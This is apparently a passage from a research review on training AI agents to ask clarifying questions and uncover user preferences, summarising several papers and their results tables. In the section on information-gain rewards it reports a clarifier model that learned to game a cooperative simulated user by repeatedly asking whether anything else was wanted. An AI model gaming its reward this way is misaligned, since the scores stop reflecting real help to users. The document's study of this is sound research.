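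- "Which table in the sales database leaves out returned orders?" The answer would change the totals, but the manager has never opened the database. "What tone would you like?" is no better, because the manager hasn't decided yet.
- "Do you mean the fiscal or the calendar quarter?" The manager replies "fiscal" at once, but the agent has already added up the calendar quarter and sends that.

The wording of the last question is fine, so training the agent to write better questions would not help. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder similarly asked which files needed changing and then often searched for them again.

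The decision rule for asking accounts for the same factors. A question saves nothing if its answer wouldn't change what the agent does, and *q*, the chance that the answer helps, is low if the user doesn't know the answer or the agent ignores it.

### What coding agents most need to know

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which answers to clarifying questions change an agent's work and which ones users can give. They started with 112 software issues that expert reviewers had rated as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories. These categories also covered a further 50 issues.

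One experiment tested which categories matter most. GPT-5 rewrote 500 complete issues three times each, leaving out a different random set of categories each time. A coding agent (the model Seed OSS 36B in OpenHands) then attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full versions.

The researchers estimated how much each category contributed with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it joins, across every possible order of joining. In a made-up example, an agent solves 20% of issues with neither the error message nor the version number, 40% with the message alone, 30% with the version number alone and 44% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley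 value is 17 points. The version number's value, calculated the same way, is 7 points.

In the study, the joint result was a statistical model's prediction of whether the agent would succeed. The researchers turned the values into weights that add up to 1.

| Category | Example of missing information | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 0.184 |
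| Version and environment | The version of Python | 0.163 |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the fault | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 0.105 |
| External references | What a linked page says | 0.065 |

It makes sense that error messages come first, since they often name the file containing the fault. But the ranking is tentative, because the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order an indicative trend. The values also measure how far a category moves the prediction, but not in which direction. And the predictions may not be very good. The paper reports that they were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. That baseline is hard to reconcile with an agent that failed on 76% of the tasks, since always predicting failure would be right 76% of the time if the predictions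 covered the same mix of tasks.

The researchers also argue that the information people most often leave out is not what agents most need. They write that expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the 112 issues and error information from 33%, but the two figures are swapped in their table. If the table is right, people most often leave out what agents most need, and the argument fails.

### Questions that people can answer

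GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote questions about 500 of the shortened issues. GPT-5 judged a question answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

Answerable questions tended to ask for something a person could see, copy or run. A user can share a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) but probably can't say in what order the program's middleware runs. Users could also say which version of Python they had but not which would be optimal, and could more easily supply a ten-line script than describe their whole architecture. These differences were statistically detectable but small. For the sales summary, "Can you send me the last board paper?" is easier to answer than "How does the board like its information structured?", and the agent would probably learn more from the answer.

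The full issue is only a rough guide to what its author knows. A user who didn't mention their operating system can look it up in seconds, but the judge would count a question about it as unanswerable. The researchers acknowledge that real users may know more or less than they wrote.

Longer lists of questions did not reliably help. Success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of answerable ones fell.

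### A small model that asks fewer questions

The researchers used these results to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. It asks them once, before a separate agent starts coding. CLARITI first learned to imitate 3,000 examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for a set of questions was the average of four scores:

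*r* = ¼ (*r*_new + *r*_specific + *r*_answerable + *r*_relevant).

The first score is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer. The second is the share that differ from each other and from questions asked about other issues. The third is the share that are answerable, and the fourth is the average weight of the categories they ask about. A set that scored below 0.5 on either of the first two earned nothing for the later ones. Without that rule, the model could have earned credit by asking for facts already in the issue, since those questions are always answerable.

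The researchers didn't reward solved issues directly because that would have required a complete coding run for every set of questions, which they considered impractical. The reward therefore doesn't depend on whether the coding agent uses the answers, which only the final test on 250 issues shows.

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
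| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI, trained only on examples | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI, no reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions (its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three issues). Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI got roughly 1.1 useful answers per issue and GPT-5 got 1.9. CLARITI probably needed fewer answers because it asked about more important things. For example, 26.4% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

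One issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions, which few people who report a bug could answer, was whether the spaces were explicit or came from "glue", the stretchable space that the typesetting program TeX inserts.

Without the reward for answerability, CLARITI's questions helped barely more than asking none. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering what the agent has to read. That is possible, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano had about the same share and solved 29.6% of tasks. Something else about the questions must also have changed, or chance played a part.

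CLARITI still does worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that show up only on a close reading of the code.

### Why training favours guessing

Most language models aren't trained this way. After learning to predict text, they usually go through a stage in which people or automatic graders score complete replies to a single message. Suppose a grader sees two replies to the sales request, a finished summary and the question "Fiscal or calendar quarter?" The grader can score the summary immediately, but the question hasn't yet led to a summary to score. If a correct summary scores 1 and a wrong summary or a question scores 0, a model that guesses the right quarter 70% of the time averages 0.7 by guessing and 0 by asking. If the grader waited for the manager's reply and scored the summary that followed, asking would score 1.

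Automatic tests of agents often have the same bias. *AM-Bench* and UnderSpecBench, for instance, don't count a run that ends in a sensible question as a success, so training a model to do well on them would teach it to guess.

One remedy is to simulate the next turns of the conversation before deciding which reply was better, as Zhang, Knox and Choi do in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024).

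*Learning to Ask* (2024) traces guessing to the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict the next word. A model trained this way tends to make up a plausible value when a tool needs one that the user never gave. The paper's method, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that tells the agent to ask whenever an unclear instruction hinders it. This method clearly beat existing ones on the paper's own benchmark, but prompts are unreliable. Li and colleagues found that prompted models asked about everything or asked vague questions.

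Showing a model examples of good questions may not be enough either. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, but neither model asked any questions on their main test.

Researchers then tried rewarding models for how their conversations turned out. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues trained a model on its own conversations, keeping only those that ended well. This gives a useless question in a successful conversation as much credit as the question that made it succeed. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply separately, by simulating how the conversation might continue after it and measuring how well the result serves the user's overall goal. A question can therefore earn credit for a good answer several turns later.

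### Rewarding the reply that a question obtains

CIGAsk, Li and colleagues' method, also gives each clarifying question its own credit, but without simulating the rest of the conversation. It checks whether the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. The training data consist of questions with known answers, including the PACIFIC dataset on financial tables. One is about a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can think, ask up to three clarifying questions or answer. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year.

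The credit for a question is its counterfactual information gain,

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply).

A second copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, supplies both probabilities, because scores from the model in training would shift as it learned. When Li and colleagues used the model in training to supply them instead, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% for the standard version.

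Rewarding information gain can't teach a model to ask questions if the model never asks any, so CIGAsk adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request is labeled ambiguous in the data.

| Request | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A model gets no bonus for not asking a question when the request is clear. Most requests in PACIFIC are clear, so with such a bonus, a model that never asked questions would do well.

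The full reward is

*r* = (score of the final answer) + 0.3 × IG + (bonus or penalty),

where the answer's score measures how far its words overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and IG can't go below −0.5 or above 2.

Here is an invented example. The manager means the fiscal quarter, and the unchanged copy gives the correct total a probability of 0.3. The model asks which quarter, the manager replies "fiscal", and the probability rises to 0.9. With natural logarithms, IG = ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10, so the question earns 0.3 × 1.10 = 0.33. If the final answer is right, the total is 1 + 0.33 + 0.30 = 1.63. A lucky guess would earn 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and a wrong guess with no overlap −0.30. If the model asks only "Could you give me more context?" and the manager repeats the request, IG is about 0 and the model still has to guess. (In training, the information gain goes to the question itself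 and the other two parts to the whole attempt, and the method rescales them separately, so the total is only a guide.)

The table shows the results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters unless stated.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt: always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
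| Prompt: choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, 3 billion parameters | 0.673 | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus or penalty | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus and penalty are the main reason the model asks questions, while information gain makes those questions more useful. Without information gain, the average score on requests where the model asked a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700.

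The model asks about 26% of clear requests (last column), and because most requests are clear, about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Information gain is partly responsible, since it rewards a helpful reply even when the data label the request as clear. With Gemma-2-9B, the same method asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the problem isn't inherent in the method. That version scored 0.774, against 0.726 for SGP, a rival method with the same underlying model, although the two studies tested their models differently.

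Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are hard to interpret. For example, a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3 led to a score of 0.702, worse than the 0.736 with no bonus. This drop has no obvious reason, so scores may vary by several points between runs by chance.

The method also depends on the user answering correctly. When a small model played the user, CIGAsk's score fell to 0.677. Li and colleagues checked eight of that model's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. For example, when the question was which period the user meant, the model's answer was fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to the second quarter. During training, wrong answers like this would earn a good question little credit or even a penalty.

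### Rewarding what a question reveals about the goal

CIGAsk requires a known correct answer, but many tasks end in a series of actions rather than an answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a question for making the user's goal easier to predict. They used τ-Bench, a simulated customer service desk where an agent handles shop orders or flight bookings. After each tool call, a separate small model called the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question.

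Let *G* be a written statement of the customer's goal, *L* its length in tokens (words or parts of words), *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply. The reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)].

If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, nothing changes, so *R* = 0. A question that only adds distracting text can score below zero, so not asking is sometimes better.

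In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and settle the difference with a gift card. Before the clarifier asks anything, the average log-probability per token of the goal is −3.26. If the clarifier asks which payment method to use, the customer names the card and the average rises to −2.62, a reward of 0.65. Each token of the goal is then about 1.9 times as likely on average (*e*^0.65 ≈ 1.9). If the clarifier instead asks whether the customer still wants the grey sneakers, the customer says yes, and the reward is −0.05.

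The clarifier soon learned to exploit a cooperative simulated user. It kept asking whether the user wanted to add anything else, and the user would reveal the next part of the goal. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user that answered such questions with "No, that's all." Whether a question counts as good therefore depends heavily on how the simulated user behaves.

The clarifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was trained only on shop tasks and tested with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

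| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained 1.7B model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

Deng and colleagues report that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, though their figures for the five agents average 27.0%. All five agents did better on both kinds of task, but on average they completed only one or two more of the 115 shop tasks and two or three more of the 50 airline tasks. Success rose from 35.7% to 40.0% with DeepSeek-R1, the strongest agent on average, and from 33.3% to 39.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2. But DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 39.6% with the larger untrained clarifier, so training made little difference to success in that case, though it cut the number of questions from 2.7 to 0.7 per task.

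Missing information accounted for few of the agent Qwen3-8B's failures. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks when the customer started with a vague request, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start. The clarifier therefore improved results nearly as much as a full explanation did.

The researchers also tried rewarding questions based on a language model's judgment of their quality, but a question can read well without getting the agent any useful information. With that reward, the same agent completed only 13.2% of tasks, fewer than with no clarifier.

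The clarifier's timing also causes problems, because it can ask a question only after the agent has called a tool. One customer asked for a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have been the limit for the upgrade alone or for the whole ticket. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which one the customer meant.

The reward increases with anything that helps predict the goal statement, even if it would not change what the agent does. CIGAsk comes closer to testing whether the answer to a question changes the agent's work, since it measures the effect on the final answer.

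### Asking about hidden goals

Asking ought to help when a person has definite goals and answers every question. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this with planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. The human in each puzzle had four or five goals on average, and the model had to list them all. It saw only about two of the goals, along with the human's plan, which was based on false beliefs about the starting position.

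No model asked a question without being told to, though the prompt called for a final answer and so did little to invite questions. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered them. The table shows how often a model listed exactly the right goals, as a simple average over five kinds of puzzle. The researchers used two wordings of the prompt.

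| Model | Wording | Without asking | After asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | First | 18% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Second | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | First | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Second | 23% | 24% |

Asking helped Gemma, especially on the block puzzles, where its share of exact answers rose from 13% to 42% with the first wording. With the same wording, asking made Qwen less accurate, and its share of exact answers on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. After asking, 36% of Qwen's lists included goals that the human didn't have, up from 11%.

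The simulated human sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to work out, and sometimes said something false, for example that the robot's list was already complete. The study doesn't separate these cases, so it can't show whether the models asked bad questions, received bad answers or misused good ones.

### When there is no fixed intent to recover

All these methods assume that the user has a definite intent before the agent asks. CLARITI's training treats the full issue as the truth, CIGAsk has a correct answer, and Deng and colleagues have *G*. They state the assumption openly when they use Bayes' theorem to rewrite the reward. Leaving out the division by length, it becomes

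log [P(*A* | *G*, *Q*, *x*) / P(*A* | *Q*, *x*)],

so a reply scores highly if a user with this goal would give it and most other users would not. The step works only if P(*G* | *x*, *Q*) = P(*G* | *x*), which means that the question itself doesn't affect what the user wants.

That is reasonable for a gift card number or a year in a financial table, and for the sales manager's quarter, because the manager meant one or the other all along. It fails for the tone. A developer could wait until the manager had approved a summary, write down that it "opens with the bad news" and use this as *G*. A simulated user with that statement would answer "What tone would you like?" at once, and the question would earn a high reward. The real manager would have said, "I'm not sure," so the model would learn to rely on a question that doesn't work.

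A question can also create the preference it asks about. The manager may have no preference about the opening paragraph until the agent shows two versions and the manager realises that the blunt one is better. *DiscoverLLM*, by Kim and colleagues, allows for this by simulating a user whose preferences take shape during the conversation.

The assumption causes a different problem when several results are acceptable. Suppose the data record that the manager received a page of prose, although slides would have been just as welcome. The model asks "Prose or slides?", the simulated user says "prose", and the probability of the recorded result doubles from 0.5 to 1. CIGAsk would reward the question with 0.3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.21, plus the bonus of 0.3 if the data label the request as ambiguous. The model would learn to ask too often, because it is rewarded for a question that didn't help the manager. Listing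 both formats as correct in the data would avoid this, but someone would have to know that both were acceptable.

Users can be wrong about what they need, even when they have a definite goal. TRW's users said they needed a response in under a second, and only the prototype showed that four seconds would satisfy them most of the time. A model trained to recover stated goals would have settled on the one-second limit.

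## Needs that users cannot state until they see a result

TRW's users had a wrong answer, but the sales manager cannot answer a question about tone at all until there are drafts to compare.

### Why a well-aimed question can fail

Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks a model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The model writes it in a neutral, formal tone, and the user asks for a "unique" tone instead. The model asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. An emotional version is too much, and a milder version feels too distant. Several turns later, the user realises that the essay should hold back emotionally but still reveal something personal.

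The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. People can answer a question about a preference only if they have the preference and can put it into words.
2. In open-ended work, some preferences take shape only when people see concrete results.
3. An agent that asks about such a preference before showing anything will get no answer, or one that the user makes up on the spot.
4. The agent should therefore show something first, even if it is rough or partly wrong.

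The argument depends mostly on the claim that results shape preferences. Kim and colleagues take this claim from design research, including Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner*, which they cite for the idea that people come to understand their goals by creating and exploring possible outcomes.

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, observed this in nine industrial designers with at least five years' experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train, and thought aloud while working. After 26 minutes, one designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails, was shocked, and decided to change the toilets too. He could not have stated that goal at the start, because it came from pursuing a possible solution. Dorst and Cross conclude that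 designers develop the problem and the solution together, with each partial solution changing how they see the problem. A later study of a design team, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* (2013), found that such episodes occurred regularly and that the designers often expressed uncertainty during them.

This evidence only partly supports the argument, because the designers were doing the design work themselves. A manager who reads an agent's draft may learn less from it than someone who has struggled to write one.

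A user who says "I'm not sure" may also have a preference but lack the words for it. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight experienced users of language models for *Conversations in Space* and found that many could not express what they wanted from such tools until the session prompted them to reflect. A list of named tones might be enough for such a user, but it would not help someone who has to read the opening paragraph to know whether "restrained" is right.

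### A simulated user who discovers what it wants

To train a model for this situation, Kim and colleagues needed a simulated user that could not simply report its goal. Their method, DiscoverLLM, starts from a finished work, such as a story from an online writing forum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the requirements the work meets, makes them gradually more general, and arranges the resulting intents in trees, with broad ones at the top and specific ones below. On average, a work has 27 intents in five or six trees, which cover aspects such as subject and tone.

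Let *I*ₜ be the set of intents that the user has discovered by turn *t*. The intents within reach are the undiscovered children of those in *I*ₜ:

*F*(*I*ₜ) = {*v* : parent(*v*) ∈ *I*ₜ and *v* ∉ *I*ₜ}.

The user can state only the intents in *I*ₜ. When the model replies, the user discovers any intent within reach that the reply satisfies or asks about directly:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*v* ∈ *F*(*I*ₜ) : the reply satisfies *v* or asks about it}.

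In the paper's example, the user wants a poem that includes an animal. In the tree, "pet" is below "animal", and "cat" and "indoors" are below "pet". The table follows one possible conversation, and the wolf, the rabbit and the parrot in it are invented.

| Turn | The model's reply | What the user discovers | What the user can say next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | "Animal" is already known | "Write a poem with an animal in it" |
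| 1 | A poem about a wolf | Nothing | "The animal isn't quite right" |
| 2 | A poem about a dog in a field | "Pet" | "Maybe another type of pet?" |
| 3 | "What type of pet?" | Nothing | "I'm not sure" |
| 4 | Three openings, with a cat, a rabbit and a parrot | "Cat" | "The cat" |

The question in turn 3 is clear and relevant, but the user can't answer it because "cat" is not yet in *I*ₜ. "Would you like a cat?" would have worked because it names the missing intent. If the cat in turn 4 were asleep on a sofa, the user would also discover "indoors" in that turn, because the simulator checks an intent's children as soon as a reply satisfies the intent.

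Near misses, options that are related but wrong, can also help. Each intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss lowers it by 0.25. When the threshold reaches zero, the intent moves up one state, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. The wolf therefore has a one-in-four chance of making "pet" an emerging intent, which would let the user hint at "a smaller animal". Four near misses are always enough to move an intent up one state. This rule represents how people work out what they like partly by seeing options they dislike.

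### The reward and the training

The reward for a reply is the number of intents it uncovers, minus a penalty for length:

*r* = (|*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ|) − min(0.001 × max(0, *n* − 250), 1),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the reply. If the three openings in turn 4 take 450 tokens, the reply earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. "What type of pet?" earns 0. The penalty never exceeds 1, so even a very long reply that uncovers one intent scores no worse than a short one that uncovers none. The penalty had little effect in a separate test with Qwen3-8B. Without it, the model uncovered slightly more and used only 2% more tokens.

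Kim and colleagues built trees from 500 stories, 500 news articles and 500 drawings in SVG, a format that describes images in code. Gemini 3 Flash played the user for five turns per conversation. At each turn, GPT-4o mini wrote one reply and a version of GPT-4.1 with instructions to explore wrote another. The conversation continued from the reply with the higher reward.

The researchers then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, first to imitate the winning conversations and then to prefer the winning reply to the losing one at each turn. They also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, in which it talked to the simulated user and received the reward directly.

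### Results with simulated users

The discovery score is the share of intents that the user has discovered by the end of the conversation. It leaves out intents that every model uncovered or that none did, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure the share of all intents they uncovered. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
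|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Untrained, with a prompt to help users discover what they want | 39.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Imitation only | 34.9% | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Imitation and preferences | 44.0% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| All three stages | 45.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

All the trained versions had the same prompt as the second row. Compared with that row, full training added six or seven points in writing and less than two in drawing. The gains of over 10% in the paper's abstract are relative, and the paper calculates them from the best of several trained versions for each task. Full training also cut the model's output in creative writing from about 3,010 tokens per conversation to 2,050.

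The finished works improved less. GPT-5.1 judged what share of the most specific intents each final work satisfied, and full training raised this share by 1.7 to 3 percentage points, to between 34% and 39%. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to the difficulty of the task in five turns and partly to a lack of variety in the options that models offer.

When trained only by imitation, Qwen learned to keep offering alternatives. In creative writing, 43% of its three-turn sequences contained only questions or multiple options, while 91% of the untrained model's contained only single drafts. Neither habit works well, because users have to see an option developed before they can state more specific preferences. The fully trained model switched more often between asking questions or offering options and writing single drafts.

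Llama's discovery score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0% when it was prompted to help users discover what they want. It responded mainly by asking clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. Kim and colleagues also attribute CollabLLM's low scores to such questions, since its training rewards useful questions. Training with DiscoverLLM raised Llama's score in drawing to 51.6% but did not improve its score in technical writing.

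Llama's failure follows from the simulator's rules, so it can't confirm that real people would be equally unable to answer. The rules may also be too generous to some questions, because they treat naming an intent as equivalent to showing it. That seems fair for a cat. For the essay, though, a simulated user who had got as far as "personal but composed" would recognise the tone they wanted as soon as the model asked, "Personally revealing but emotionally restrained?", while many real people would have to read a paragraph in that tone first.

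Kim and colleagues checked whether the gains depended on details of their simulator. They changed the model that played the user, and in other tests made near misses count for more or let the user consider all the trees at once. The trained Llama stayed 2.8 to 4.4 points ahead of the best alternative. It also did best with CollabLLM's simulated user, who knows from the start what the finished document should say. Learning to explore therefore doesn't seem to have made it worse at helping people with definite goals.

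### The study with 75 people

The researchers also recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay. Each worked with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B, chosen at random, for at least eight turns and rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

| Version | Share who rated the interaction 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| Trained with DiscoverLLM | 84% |
| Untrained | 78% |
| Untrained, with the prompt | 72% |

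If each group had 25 people, the trained model led the untrained version by one or two people and the prompted one by three. Differences this small could easily be chance. The trained model also received higher ratings for the finished text, and its ratings were already high by the third turn, while the other two improved only later. People needed no more time with it than with the others.

The prompted version ranked last with human participants, although it had beaten the untrained version in creative writing with simulated users. Some participants complained that it "wasted time" before getting started, a complaint the simulated user never makes. The groups were so small that the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the discovery score as a measure of satisfaction.

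Some participants said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" and "knew my needs". Others found its options overwhelming or standardised. One complained that the model removed an idea completely when asked only to adjust it.

### Discovery or steering?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge two simplifying assumptions about users. They assume that users' preferences already exist in latent form, so the model can bring them out but can't create them, and that users never take back something they have discovered.

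The researchers checked the second assumption in the 75 conversations and found real reversals in only four. One person first wanted a fantasy and then something "grounded in reality", and another asked for free verse and later for rhyme. The true number could be higher, because the researchers checked only the possible reversals that a language model had picked out. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average, and nobody had to show the result to a board. People may change their minds more often over a week of work with real consequences.

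The first assumption is harder to check. Suppose the manager reads a blunt draft and says, "Yes, that's what I want." The draft may have helped the manager recognise an existing leaning, or it may have created the preference because the manager saw it first. Psychologists call the second effect anchoring, in which what people see first pulls their later judgements towards it. Kim and colleagues mention a related effect, fixation, in which people struggle to move away from an output that looks complete and polished.

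People may not notice the influence themselves. In the study of train litter, Dorst and Cross scattered facts about discarded newspapers across the information sheets that designers could request. All nine designers, like all 21 students who had done the exercise earlier, concluded that the train should collect newspapers separately and presented this as their own original idea. The shared information evidently led them to it, yet they were convinced that it would beat their competitors' designs. The experiment concerned ideas rather than preferences, and the idea was sensible, since newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents. But the result suggests that a comment such as "knew my needs" is weak evidence that the model discovered the user's needs, because a user the model had steered could say the same thing.

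Simulated users can't settle the question either. Their trees are complete before the conversation starts, so they can't form a new preference in response to what the model shows them.

A better test would vary the order in which people see the drafts. For example, researchers could show 200 managers a blunt draft and a reassuring one with the same facts, with half of them reading the blunt one first. If 60% of each group chose the blunt draft, the order would have made no difference, as expected if the comparison revealed an existing preference. If 75% of those who read the blunt draft first chose it, compared with 45% of those who read it second, the order would have influenced many of the managers.

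Equal shares would not rule out steering, because both groups chose from the same two drafts. The researchers could ask again a week later, with newly written drafts in several tones. A manager who had discovered a lasting preference for bluntness should choose a blunt draft again, while one who had only liked a particular sentence might not. The 75-person study compared models and did not vary the drafts in this way, so its results fit either explanation.

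Until somebody runs such a test, it seems sensible for an agent to show two or three clearly different, unfinished options side by side instead of one polished draft. Ordinary chat makes it awkward to compare options this way. Seven of the eight people whom Amin and colleagues interviewed had trouble exploring alternatives, and one compared them by opening two browser tabs. The researchers then built an interface that adds a branching map of the conversation to the chat. In a five-day trial with 24 people, participants kept writing in the chat and used the map to revisit and compare alternatives, though some hardly used it and some weren't sure which earlier messages a branch still took into account.

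### A new constraint or a changed mind

After reading a draft, the manager may ask for something new for several reasons, and the agent should treat them differently.

| The manager's message | What has happened | Could a question at the start have brought it out? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One page, please. I forgot to say." | The manager reveals a constraint they already had | Yes | Add it to the earlier instructions |
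| "Now I see it, open with the bad news." | The manager has discovered a preference | Probably not without samples | Add it to the earlier instructions |
| "Use the calendar quarter after all." | The manager has changed their mind | No | Replace the fiscal quarter and redo the figures |

An instruction such as "Leave out Asia" could be a constraint that the manager forgot to mention or a new decision, and the wording doesn't always show which. Either way, the agent can check whether it conflicts with an earlier instruction. If it does, the new instruction should normally replace the old one, and the agent has to find every part of the work that depended on the old instruction.

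Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well models keep up with such changes. They took tasks with answers that a program can check and worked backwards from each request to invent a conversation that ends with it. Along the way, the user reveals or revises details, or switches to a related task. In their restaurant example, the user adds "I am vegan", changes New York to Brooklyn, or goes from finding a restaurant to booking a table. In the main test, each kind of change occurred twice in a conversation of up to seven turns. By the last turn, the model had all the information in the original request.

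The table shows the share of tasks that four of the nine models solved, first with the whole request in one message and then with the changing conversation.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
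| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

GPT 5.1's zero is a special case because it kept running out of its 100 tool calls per turn, after spending nearly all of them reading files and searching the code. DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200, so its steady score in code repair is not directly comparable.

The length of the conversation doesn't explain the drop in maths. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It solved 87.5% when the researchers repeated messages to stretch the conversation to seven turns, but 82.0% when they used the three extra turns for further changes.

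Tack and colleagues conclude that switching tasks causes the most trouble. In their tests of GPT 5.5 with two changes of the same kind, the results support this for maths and database queries but not for search.

| Changes | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
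| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |

In document search, revealing the details gradually hurt performance far more than changing them did. The researchers don't explain this, but a model that starts searching with half the clues may settle on a wrong candidate and stick with it. The code results come from only 50 tasks, so the rise from 86% to 90% is a difference of two tasks.

Most tracking errors also came from switches. After each turn of the maths conversations, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. The model evidently could usually replace one number with another, but it sometimes lost track of which question to answer.

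The revisions are probably easier to handle than a real change of mind. The simulated user introduces many of them with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", which makes clear that the old value is wrong. A manager who says "the auditors prefer calendar quarters" leaves the agent to work out whether to change the summary. The simulated user also follows a script, so the model's output can't prompt a new wish. Kim and colleagues' simulated user responds to what it sees but never takes anything back. Neither benchmark includes a user who drops an earlier requirement because of a draft, as TRW's customer did with the one-second limit.

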